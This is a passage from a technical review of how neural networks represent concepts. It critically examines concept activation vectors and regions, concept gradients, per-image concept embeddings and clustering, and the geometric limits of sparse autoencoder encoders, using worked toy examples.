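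Crabbé and van der Schaar checked their classifiers with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among individual examples. The test rules out luck, but not this shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the digit classes. A better control would adapt Hewitt and Liang's. We could give all images of a digit the same arbitrary label, for instance counting every 0, 3 and 7 as positive, and see whether the classifier does just as well.

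The medical example in the same paper has a related weakness. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. They then used classifiers to look for doctors' five grades for how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers detected the grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and higher grades went with higher mortality. The paper therefore presents the network as having rediscovered medical knowledge.

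However, the grades follow from two Gleason scores that the network received as inputs, so a classifier could work out the grade from any layer that preserves those scores. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much the training contributed. The classifiers also used a linear kernel, so the example provides no evidence for curved regions.

Like a vector, a region can have the wrong label. In a small test on film reviews, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted a region for "positive adjective" using 90 sentences that contained one and 90 random lines of poetry that didn't. The resulting classifier was 87 per cent accurate on new examples, but it may have partly detected the difference between prose and verse.

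### Getting a direction back

A region has no single direction in which to move an activation, so the TCAV question of what would happen with more stripes has no obvious meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest using the gradient of the density, ∇ρ, as a local concept vector, but they don't test it. The gradient points towards (1, 1) at the tiger and the opposite way at the zebra. If the tiger logit is the sum of the two activations, more stripes raise the logit at the tiger and lower it at the zebra.

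Density measures how typical an activation is, not how striped the animal is. At (2, 2), which is further out than any example, the density gradient points back towards the tiger at (1, 1). A step along this gradient, meant to add stripes, lowers the tiger logit because it leads to a more typical striped animal.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, avoid this by fitting a function c(a) that predicts how strongly the concept is present. They then compute how much the logit changes per unit of the concept:

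CG = (∇c · ∇hₖ) / ‖∇c‖²

Many small changes to the activations would raise the concept by the same amount, and the formula uses the smallest. If c is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and the result has the same sign as TCAV's sensitivity. For the animals, we can use c = a₁a₂, which is 1 for the striped ones and −1 for the others. Its gradient is (a₂, a₁). With the same tiger logit, the concept gradient is 1 at the tiger, −1 at the zebra and 0.5 at the extreme tiger (2, 2), where the sign no longer flips.

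To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a small network on a sum of two concepts, each a sine function of one input, so they knew the true effect of each concept. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. But both sine functions rise steadily over the range of inputs, so a simple threshold would separate high values of each concept from low ones. The test therefore shows that concept gradients estimate the size of an effect better, but it doesn't show whether they work for a concept with no flat boundary.

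They also ranked the 112 bird attributes by importance for each picture and checked what share of the attributes present were in the top 30. With Inception-v3, it was 98 per cent for concept gradients and 73 per cent for TCAV. Here too, an explanation scores well by ranking the attributes present in the picture highly, whether or not the network used them. If a network identified a species by its beak alone, a correct explanation would rank the beak first and score badly.

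The concept function is another reason for caution. Bai and colleagues obtain it by copying the network and training the copy's later layers to predict the concepts. The copy can therefore learn to compute a concept that the original network never computed.

When concepts overlap, it matters whether their gradients are computed separately or jointly. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The separate gradients are 1 and about 1.09, so both concepts seem to raise the output. The joint gradients are −9 and 10, because raising c₀ while keeping c₁ fixed requires a large drop in x₁. Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version, since the joint one found only 31 per cent of the bird attributes in the top 30. But that benchmark doesn't test which version describes the network better, and only the joint version measures the effect of changing one concept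 while the other stays the same.

Walker keeps a single vector but computes it from the boundary between two concepts. The method finds pairs of nearby activations, one from each concept. It scales the difference within each pair to length one and looks for the vector most similar to all these differences. In a digit classifier, with the digits as concepts, this concept boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's logit more than a CAV did, and it lowered the other digit's logit more.

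Walker also found that boundary vectors add up better. The vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 was usually closest to the vector from 1 to 3. Differences of averages have this property automatically, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The method also still needs a flat boundary. For the four animals, the differences between neighbouring corners are (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which cancel out as the averages did.

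Extracting a vector from a non-linear classifier can fail in the same way. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a method that trains a non-linear predictor, averages the outer products of its gradients with themselves, and uses the main directions of the resulting matrix as concept vectors. For the animals, where the predictor is a₁a₂, this matrix has no main direction. The matrix shows that both activations matter, but not that their signs must match.

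The nudge can also follow a curve. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for text-to-image models. It fits a curve γ through the activations and finds each activation's position z on the curve. To add an amount α of the concept, it adds the vector γ(z + α) − γ(z) to the activation. This vector is the same everywhere if the curve is a straight line, but on a circle, activations on opposite sides move in opposite directions. The curve has only one dimension, so it suits a concept that changes gradually, such as age, better than one split between tigers and zebras.

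### Do current models need curved boundaries?

Recent tests mostly find little benefit from curved boundaries. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared linear CAVs with two non-linear classifiers on the final activations of large vision models. One of the non-linear classifiers was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, like CAR's. With DINOv2, the best linear method and both non-linear ones had an AUC of 0.88 for 39 facial attributes in CelebA and 0.91 for four concepts in pictures of skin lesions.

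The results for language models are similar. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in three models. Both methods detected easy concepts almost perfectly and stayed near chance on hard ones, such as some syntactic concepts. So when a linear probe fails, the model doesn't necessarily represent the concept in a curved form.

A small sample can hide a curved boundary, though, because a flexible classifier needs more examples. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for signs of mathematical misconceptions in language models. On a dataset of 565 examples, a small neural network did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a dataset of 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, but only by 0.007 to 0.032 on a score from 0 to 1.

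A fixed vector can fail completely when a concept needs a curved boundary. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that adding a difference of averages had no effect on a language model's output for concepts that a non-linear probe could detect but a linear one couldn't. A vector may also fail when a linear probe succeeds, because the probe may have little to do with the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small language models, the features behind a probe's score were largely different from those that drive the generated text.

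The clearest gain comes from a task like the four-animal example. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect agreement between tokens in the Pythia language models. Agreement depends on whether two properties match, just as having stripes depended on whether two activations had the same sign. A probe that multiplies two weighted sums of the activations beat a linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC.

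A probe that multiplies two weighted sums is a good compromise between a vector and a region. Lee and Kondor proved that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only probes of limited complexity, as they precisely define it, that remain the same family under every affine map. Linear probes have degree one, and products of two weighted sums have degree two. Such a product is much less flexible than a Gaussian region, so it is less able to fit a concept that the network doesn't represent. It would separate the striped animals from the others, and its two vectors would show which properties it had combined.

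## What if a concept forms several clusters that overlap with other concepts?

A concept activation region can have several pieces, but every activation still lies either inside or outside it. Mikriukov and colleagues remove this restriction too, by fitting a separate vector to each picture of a concept and studying all the vectors together. The vectors for cars can then form several clusters, some of which can also contain vectors for trucks. Their method is a small change to an older one, Net2Vec, but it drops Net2Vec's assumptions that a single vector represents each concept and that concepts don't overlap.

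### One weight per channel

A convolutional layer computes one number per channel at each position, and a channel's values across all positions form a coarse map of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked in *Net2Vec* whether one channel is enough to represent a concept or whether the network spreads it over many. They used Broden pictures with masks, which are people's markings of the pixels that belong to each concept.

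Net2Vec learns one weight wₖ for each channel k, so that a weighted sum of the maps reproduces the masks:

score at position p = Σₖ wₖ aₖ(p)

Positions with a positive score count as part of the concept. In the original version, aₖ(p) is 1 if the activation is among the channel's highest 0.5 per cent and 0 otherwise. Later versions use the activation itself. The weights are the same for every position and picture, so they form one concept vector.

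The usual measure of success is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single channel for 76 per cent of the concepts. Most of the failures were concepts with few examples or very small objects. Concepts also shared channels. One channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

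Fong and Vedaldi then compared the concept vectors with one another. The vectors closest to "dog" were "cat" (cosine 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). But when they fitted the vectors to predict whether a picture contains a dog anywhere, the closest were "muzzle" and "paw". The network and layer were the same, so the task used to fit the vectors partly determines which concepts seem to overlap.

### One vector per picture

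Mikriukov and colleagues fit the same kind of weights to one picture and its mask at a time, and call the result a local concept embedding (LoCE). Each of the picture's many positions serves as a training example.

Fitting Net2Vec to small random groups of pictures would be less useful for finding sub-groups. If 10 out of 100 car pictures show distant cars, the chance that a random group of ten contains at least seven of them is less than one in a million. Almost every group would therefore give a vector for a mixture of sub-groups.

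A LoCE has a different meaning from a Net2Vec vector, though. It describes what distinguishes this cat from the rest of this picture. Suppose a layer has one channel for fluffy textures and one for pointed shapes, and a cat's activations are always (1, 1). A fluffy rug has the activations (1, 0) and a picket fence has (0, 1). If we subtract the background from the cat, we get

- on the rug: (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)
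- in front of the fence: (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0).

The two vectors are perpendicular even though the network represents the two cats identically. Clusters of LoCEs therefore may not reflect how the network represents cats. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to context and use it to search for images. The nearest neighbours of a cat beside a monitor were other cats beside monitors or laptops.

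### How mixed are the clusters?

The main experiments covered six vision networks. Four are classifiers trained on ImageNet (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN), and two are object detectors trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes (YOLOv5 and DETR). ViT, SWIN and DETR are transformers. The concepts were 19 COCO categories covering people, vehicles and animals, with 3,212 masks in 2,382 pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues also used 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 165 pictures of capybaras, which the networks had not been trained on.

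They grouped the vectors by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most compatible groups until only one is left. They then split the resulting tree from the top down. A branch became a cluster once more than 80 per cent of its vectors belonged to one concept, or once it was too small to split further, with the limit set at 5 per cent of all the vectors.

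Purity measures how well the clusters match the labels. It is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) Σ (size of the largest concept in each cluster)

Suppose one cluster contains 8 cars and 2 trucks, and another contains 5 trucks, 3 buses and 2 cars. The purity is (8 + 5)/20 = 0.65. On the real data, it varied greatly between networks and between layers:

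| Network | COCO: middle, deep, last layer | VOC: middle, deep, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.56, 0.41 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.28, 0.44, 0.60 |
| DETR | 0.40, 0.48, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.68, 0.30 |
| ViT | 0.25, 0.33, 0.45 | 0.26, 0.41, 0.63 |
| SWIN | not tested, 0.46, 0.61 | not tested, 0.55, 0.72 |

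Even in the best layer on COCO, which has a purity of 0.61, 39 per cent of the vectors are in a cluster where another concept is the most common. But purity also depends on when the method stops splitting clusters. If we split the second cluster in the example into one with 5 trucks and another with 3 buses and 2 cars, the purity rises to 0.80, although the vectors haven't changed. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, which reaches 1 when every vector has its own cluster. The method found 24 to 28 clusters on VOC and 17 to 21 on COCO, so some of VOC's advantage may come from the extra clusters.

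Mikriukov and colleagues take the large number of clusters as further evidence that one vector per concept is too simple. This is weak evidence, because 17 to 21 clusters for 19 concepts is about one per concept, and the size limit largely determines how many there are.

A check that doesn't use clustering supports the finding that concepts mix. More than 20 per cent of a vector's immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept. A retrieval score based on the five nearest vectors is close to 1 when those vectors share the query's concept. It ranged from 0.28 in a middle layer of ViT to 0.73 in DETR's second encoder layer. In that DETR layer, the score was 0.92 for people and 0.68 for vehicles.

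### How far apart are two concepts?

Separation compares the gap between a concept and all the others with the concept's own spread:

separation = (smallest distance to a vector of another concept) / (average distance within the concept)

If the vectors for three cars lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the nearest bus lies at 5, the gap is 3 and the average distance between cars is 4/3, so the separation is 3 divided by 4/3, or 2.25. In DETR's second encoder layer, the separation was 0.73 for zebras and 0.66 for giraffes, but only 0.14 for cars and 0.11 for both trucks and buses. Capybaras were well separated in most networks. Their separation in EfficientNet's last layer was 0.74, compared with 0.07 for both cats and dogs.

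The numerator depends on a single pair of vectors. If someone also labels the car at 2 as a bus, the separation of cars falls from 2.25 to 0. Separation also tends to fall as the number of examples grows, because a close pair becomes more likely. Cars have more examples than any other concept except people. The ranking of concepts is therefore less reliable than the size of the differences suggests.

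Mikriukov and colleagues also mapped the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. They then fitted the map with a Gaussian mixture, a set of oval clouds that can overlap. Many concepts needed more than one oval, and ovals from different concepts often overlapped.

These maps are useful for finding pictures to inspect, but they are weak evidence about the original space. On a flat map, at most three points can be equally far apart, so 19 equally distant concepts would have to appear at unequal distances. A single curved cloud of points can also need several ovals to cover it. The confusion between cars, trucks and buses also appears in the hierarchical clusters and the separation scores, which use the original vectors, so it does not depend on the maps.

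### Near cars and distant cars

To look for sub-concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues clustered only the vectors for cars and averaged each cluster. In both object detectors, they found separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. When they used each cluster's average vector to predict masks, the masks picked out cars at that cluster's distance. In the four classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters.

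They suggest two reasons for the difference. ImageNet pictures mostly show one large object, so classifiers are trained on few distant cars, and the deep layers of classifiers often have too few positions to represent a small object. Either reason would matter to someone who wanted to use the network in a vehicle.

However, they chose the cut-off for these clusters by hand, and a picture of a distant car shows not just a smaller car but also more road, more buildings and often other cars. The vectors for people show the same difficulty. They formed small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, but a surfer is both in a particular pose and surrounded by water. One could test the distance clusters by pasting the same car at different sizes onto the same background.

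### Is one vector really not enough?

If a concept had several distinct clusters, we would expect one vector to predict its masks worse than several vectors do. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the methods on COCO. These are the average IoUs for the layers they used to study separation:

| Network | Each picture's own vector | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all the concept's vectors | Net2Vec |
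|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The column for each picture's own vector gives an upper limit, because each vector is tested on the picture it was fitted to. The cluster averages also have an advantage, because the comparison uses whichever average matches best. Even so, they beat Net2Vec by only 0.05 to 0.08 in the two detectors.

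In EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, Net2Vec's single vector was within 0.01 of the ceiling. The cluster averages did clearly worse than Net2Vec in ViT and SWIN, although Mikriukov and colleagues describe the two methods as consistently comparable. So representing a concept with a single vector seems to make its pixels only slightly harder to find in the last layers of these classifiers, and somewhat harder in the detectors.

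Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that a large gap between Net2Vec and the average of all the vectors indicates a spread-out concept, but the gap evidently depends on more than the shape of the concept. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) found that the average did slightly better than Net2Vec, with an IoU of 0.48 against 0.45 in late layers. They used different pictures and a different training objective, and it isn't clear which change reversed the earlier result.

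Failed fits also lower some of the averages. A fit fails when the predicted mask doesn't overlap the true one at all. This happened for 6.7 per cent of the test pictures in SWIN's last layer and 10.2 per cent in ViT's, compared with 0.6 per cent in DETR's second encoder layer. In SWIN, 96.7 per cent of the fits failed in the first layer tested and 47.6 per cent in the third. SWIN processes a picture in separate windows and merges them gradually, so in the early layers one set of weights may not work across a whole object.

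But the resolution at which the method compares masks also matters. When Mikriukov and colleagues raised it from 100 × 100 to 200 × 200, the failure rate fell to 7.8 per cent in the third layer but was still 71.7 per cent in the first. Many of the failures were therefore due to small objects that almost vanished when the masks were shrunk. A failed fit still produces a vector, so a cluster of such vectors might have nothing in common except small masks.

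Another reason for caution about SWIN's last layer, which had the highest purity, is its sensitivity to noise. Noise with a standard deviation of just 1 per cent of the brightness range reduced the correlation between a picture's vectors before and after the noise was added to 0.79. In the other five networks, the correlation stayed at 0.95 or above.

### Why do cars, trucks and buses mix?

By looking at the pictures in the mixed clusters, Mikriukov and colleagues identified two causes, and neither requires any confusion in the network:

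- **Labelling errors.** In some COCO pictures, the same object has one mask labelled "car" and another labelled "truck". The method then fits nearly identical masks in the same picture and gets nearly identical vectors. This would happen in any network, even one with random weights.
- **Categories that are too broad.** "Truck" includes vans, pickups and semi-trailers. The clusters for cars and buses were fairly well separated from each other, but both contained trucks. A network could distinguish pickups from semi-trailers perfectly and still have no cluster that matches the label "truck".

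Correcting the labels fixes the first problem, and splitting "truck" into narrower categories would help with the second. Any overlap that remained between correctly labelled pickups and cars would be better evidence about the network. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend these corrections but did not repeat the analysis with corrected labels.

Comparing the six networks gives some indication of what they contribute to the overlap. All six received the same pictures and masks, so label errors alone cannot explain differences between them. Every network poorly separated cars, trucks and buses from one another, buses from trains, and cats from dogs. Sheep and horses were close together in EfficientNet and SWIN but not in all the others. Boats and elephants were close in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, probably because both often appear near water.

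Comparing DETR's layers provides stronger evidence. Purity on COCO fell from 0.48 in the second encoder layer to 0.22 in the last, even though the labels were the same and hardly any fits failed in either layer. SWIN's purity of 0.61 also shows that these labels allow much purer clusters than those in DETR's last layer. Mikriukov and colleagues think that DETR's later layers focus on particular detections instead of general features of objects.

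However, we can't conclude that overlap comes from the data just because we find it in every network. Cats and dogs look alike, so six networks could easily all learn to represent them with the same features.

How a network was trained may matter as well. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) compare vision transformers concept by concept instead of giving a single score for overall similarity. They treat a concept as a curved surface in latent space, which worked better than linear alternatives in a basic check. In four transformers, they found that more supervision during training tended to make the representations less organised by meaning.

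### Clusters of concepts or clusters of backgrounds?

The rug and fence example suggests that a change of background alone could move a LoCE from one cluster to another. Schwalbe and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds in seven networks, with 20 concepts from VOC and 50 from a subset of ImageNet with masks. They cut out each object, placed it on a new background and refitted the vectors. The new backgrounds were photographs of places, patchworks of such photographs, or scenes from an image generator.

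The vectors for single pictures changed strongly with the background, but averaging them over a concept's pictures removed most of the difference. The rug and fence example shows why. The average of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (½, ½), which points in the same direction as the cat's own activations.

Averaging helps only if the backgrounds differ, though. The average for a cluster of surfers would still include the water, because every picture in that cluster has water. Sub-concept averages are therefore more likely to include the background than the average for the whole concept.

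Even vectors for whole concepts depended somewhat on the background. Schwalbe and colleagues tested vectors from ordinary pictures on objects with new backgrounds, and compared the results for each type of background with the average over all types. For the averaged vector for "boat", the IoU was 18.5 per cent higher on water and 27.6 per cent lower indoors. They draw attention to animals on roads, which a car might fail to detect, but the effect was small for most animals. For foxes, the IoU was 2.4 per cent lower on roads and 4.8 per cent higher in fields.

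To find the source of the dependence, they fitted new vectors to pictures with random backgrounds. These vectors did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original pictures. The vectors for concepts such as "cow" and "dog" improved a lot, so the original probe pictures probably caused the dependence for those concepts.

Schwalbe and colleagues attribute any remaining dependence to the network. This is plausible for boats and water, but some backgrounds may be harder than others. Machinery lowered the scores for almost every concept, and a cluttered engine room makes most objects hard to outline, whatever associations the network has learned.

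One new background per picture was about as useful as 32, so this control requires few extra images. Replacing backgrounds before clustering would show which apparent sub-concepts remain when the background no longer identifies them.

### From one score to several

A collection of vectors can reveal errors that would not show up in a single vector. Mikriukov and colleagues ranked each concept's pictures by the total distance from each picture's vector to all the others. The most distant ones included a capybara whose mask covered only its outline, a "person" with only a hand visible, and blurred photographs of cats. Some of these are mistakes to correct, and others are hard cases to add to the training data. It is not yet known whether the networks also make more mistakes on such pictures.

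The cost is that a concept no longer has one score. For a given picture, the sensitivity along an average vector is the average of the separate sensitivities:

∇h · (v₁ + v₂)/2 = (∇h · v₁ + ∇h · v₂)/2

Suppose near cars have the vector (1, 0), distant cars have (0, 1), and the gradient for the class "street" is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 for near cars, −1 for distant cars, and 0.5 along the average vector. A user who saw only the result for the average would conclude that cars raise the output for "street". With separate vectors, the user would see that only near cars do, but the explanation would have two results, and a lower cut-off for the clusters might produce five.

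LoCEs are also a poor choice for the vectors in this calculation, because they detect a concept rather than describe it. The vector for the cat on the rug has no component for fluffiness, although the cat is fluffy. It would be safer to use the clusters only to sort the pictures, then compute a difference of averages for each group with the same comparison pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues did not measure how any of their vectors affect a network's output, so the clusters don't show what later layers use.

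## Do sparse autoencoders avoid these assumptions?

Unlike the methods described so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no examples labelled by concept. It is a small network that learns to express a trained model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and people name the vectors afterwards. Nobody has to choose concept and comparison pictures, a choice that caused many of the errors in CAVs. But the way an SAE selects vectors from the dictionary also builds in assumptions about the latent space.

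### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the dictionary contains the vector (1, 0) for stripes and (0.6, 0.8) for grassland. The activation (2.6, 0.8) is then two parts stripes and one part grassland, because 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The SAE has to learn both the dictionary and a rule for finding the amounts 2 and 1. For an activation a, it computes

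z = g(Wᵀa + b) and â = Dz + c.

The encoder takes weighted sums of the activations, adds a constant to each and applies a simple non-linear function g. The result, z, lists how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors, which are the columns of D, in those amounts to get a reconstruction â. In the standard version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

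which rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses small amounts of few features. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has activations, since a network may store more features than it has dimensions.

People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Naming features this way makes the exclusive-meaning assumption again. If the top pictures all show zebras on grass, the label "stripes" is a guess, because the feature could also be responding to the grass or to the whole animal.

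The training objective can also favour mixed features. Suppose stripes and grassland have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all dictionary vectors have length 1. Reconstructing a picture with both, at (1, 1), from these two vectors adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of amounts. A single vector pointing towards (1, 1) would reconstruct it just as well and add only 1.41. An SAE with an unused feature can therefore lower its loss by learning "stripes on grassland", and the feature for stripes may then not activate on those pictures.

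### Where can a feature be active?

A feature isolates a concept only if it is active for all the concept's examples and for nothing else. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that the choice of the encoder's nonlinearity, g, limits the possible shapes of the region where a feature is active. A sparse autoencoder can therefore isolate only concepts whose examples fit such a shape.

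They start by describing g as a projection, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list in some fixed set. Suppose the weighted sums for three features are (2, −1, 0.5). Three common encoders treat them as follows:

- **ReLU** moves to the nearest list without negative numbers, (2, 0, 0.5).
- **TopK** also allows at most k numbers other than zero. With k = 1, the result is (2, 0, 0).
- **JumpReLU** sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. With a threshold of 1, the result is again (2, 0, 0). It combines a shifted ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

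A ReLU feature is active when wᵢ · a + bᵢ > 0. This is the same test that a CAV's classifier uses, so every activation on one side of a flat boundary switches the feature on. JumpReLU only shifts the boundary. Both encoders therefore still make the separability assumption for every concept that a single feature is meant to represent.

TopK keeps only the k features with the largest values before selection. With k = 1 and no bias terms, it selects feature 1 over feature 2 when (w₁ − w₂) · a > 0. This boundary passes through the origin, so multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which feature is selected. The region where a feature is active is therefore one or more pyramids with their tips at the origin. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but not a weak and a strong version of the same direction. It also allows the same number of features for every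 input, which suits concepts only if they all have the same number of dimensions.

More training can't remove these limits. Classical sparse coding, which SAEs approximate, runs a separate search on each input for the best amount of each feature. An SAE's encoder computes these amounts in one step, so training can only lead to amounts that the encoder is able to produce.

### Days of the week

According to Hindupur and colleagues, real concepts conflict with these limits because some need curved boundaries and some have more dimensions than others. Their evidence comes from earlier studies. For instance, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other work found a single direction for whether a statement is true.

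In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more such shapes in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the day or the temperature, and plotted the model's activations along their main directions of variation. The days again formed a cycle. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another dimension.

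A circle conflicts with the encoders' assumptions, but not in an obvious way. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A unit vector pointing at Wednesday then has a dot product of 1 with Wednesday and 0.62 with Tuesday and Thursday, so a ReLU feature with a cut-off of 0.8 responds only to Wednesday. A flat boundary can separate each of the other days in the same way, so an SAE could learn seven correct features.

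The concept "day of the week" as a whole is harder to represent. If words that aren't days lie in the middle of the circle, no flat boundary in these two dimensions separates all seven days from them. The seven features also don't show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, or that Monday follows Sunday. Two features, one for each axis, would preserve the order, but neither would represent a particular day.

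### An encoder that measures distance

To show that a different encoder can avoid both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed one called SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype, which is a point pᵢ in latent space, and the encoder computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖a − pᵢ‖²).

Sparsemax is a projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 2, and λ = 1. An activation at 0.5 uses only the first feature. At 0.8, the feature values are 0.9 and 0.1, and at 1 they are equal. The number of active features can vary between inputs, and each feature is active only near its prototype.

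| Encoder | What must separate a concept from the others | Can concepts differ in dimension? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | Angle | No |
| SpaDE | Distance | Yes |

Even an encoder that can isolate a concept may not learn to do so. In the four-animal example, where the tiger and the zebra lie at opposite corners of a square, SpaDE could isolate stripes with a single feature. It would need prototypes at the lion, the cow and the centre of the square. With λ = 1, only the centre feature is active for the tiger and the zebra, and it is inactive for the lion and the cow. But the tiger and the zebra then have the same code, so the decoder would produce the same reconstruction for both, and training would more likely give each animal its own prototype.

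### From toy clusters to image activations

Hindupur and colleagues tested the four encoders on data that increasingly resembled real activations. To test curved boundaries, they placed six clusters around a centre in two dimensions, alternately at distances 1 and 3. The inner three lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others.

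A feature's F1 score measures how well it detects a cluster, and is 1 if the feature is active for every point in the cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. SpaDE's best features scored 1 for both. A flat boundary could have scored 0.67 for an inner cluster by cutting it off together with one outer cluster. TopK did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster, although all six lie at different angles, as its encoder requires. So meeting an encoder's condition makes it possible to isolate a concept, but doesn't ensure that training will do so.

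All four encoders had similar reconstruction errors, so a user who compared SAEs on that measure, as people often do, would have missed the difference.

The next test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. They had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but about the same total variance. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, which meant k = 8 for the six-dimensional cluster. The other encoders used more features for clusters with more dimensions, and with one setting SpaDE matched the dimensions almost exactly. Each k tested was double the previous one, so we can't tell whether k must exceed the dimension or only reach about 80 per cent of it, but in either case no single k suits all five clusters.

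The other two tests used activations from trained networks:

- **An artificial grammar.** They trained a small transformer on sentences from a simplified English and looked for features that detect parts of speech. SpaDE's best features had an F1 of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. SpaDE used settings carried over from the toy data, and the others had the best settings from a search, so the comparison did not favour SpaDE.
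- **Photographs.** They trained SAEs with 200 features on activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the most specific features for every class, with an F1 of 1 for four of them, including tench (a fish) and French horn. In all the SAEs, some features for different classes were active together, but in SpaDE this affected only certain pairs.

These results are good evidence that the encoder influences which concepts an SAE finds. They are weaker evidence about entanglement, because the concepts in every test were mutually exclusive. Each point belonged to one cluster, and each word in the grammar had one part of speech. But stripes and grassland can appear in the same picture, and that picture's activation may not be close to a prototype for either. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't present SpaDE as the best SAE in general. They also note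 that SpaDE can split one concept into several features, as it did with one of the six clusters.

### Can several features isolate what one can't?

The limits above apply to a single feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out what changes if a concept counts as present only when several ReLU features are active together. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all:

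- **One feature** can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else.
- **Several features** can do it if the concept's hull contains none of the other points, even as a limit.

The second condition is much easier to meet. In the four-animal example, the convex hull of the tiger and the zebra is the diagonal between them, and neither the lion nor the cow is on it. One feature can be active when a₁ − a₂ > −1 and another when a₁ − a₂ < 1. Both are then active for the tiger and the zebra, but only one is active for the lion and only the other for the cow. Neither feature means "stripes" by itself, so anyone labelling features one at a time would miss the concept. But no number of ReLU features can isolate days arranged on a circle from other words in the middle, because the days' convex hull includes the middle.

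Combining features helped to varying degrees in trained SAEs. For a surrounded cluster in toy data, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. For tench in photographs, it rose from 0.45 to 0.77 with five. For sentences from one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.59 with three. Across both kinds of SAE, 12 of the 15 image and text concepts got their best score from a single TopK feature. This fits the argument of Hindupur and colleagues, because competition between features allows a TopK feature's region to have boundaries that a single ReLU feature's region can't have.

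### Merged and nested concepts

Zhang and colleagues also examined when an SAE fails to distinguish two concepts. For each concept, they identified the features that are active on every example and found the region where all those features are active. If two concepts have the same region, the SAE has merged them. With overlapping toy clusters and about two active features per input, ReLU SAEs merged 59 per cent of the concepts and TopK SAEs merged 76 per cent. With about 64 active features, roughly three quarters of the regions contained no other whole concept.

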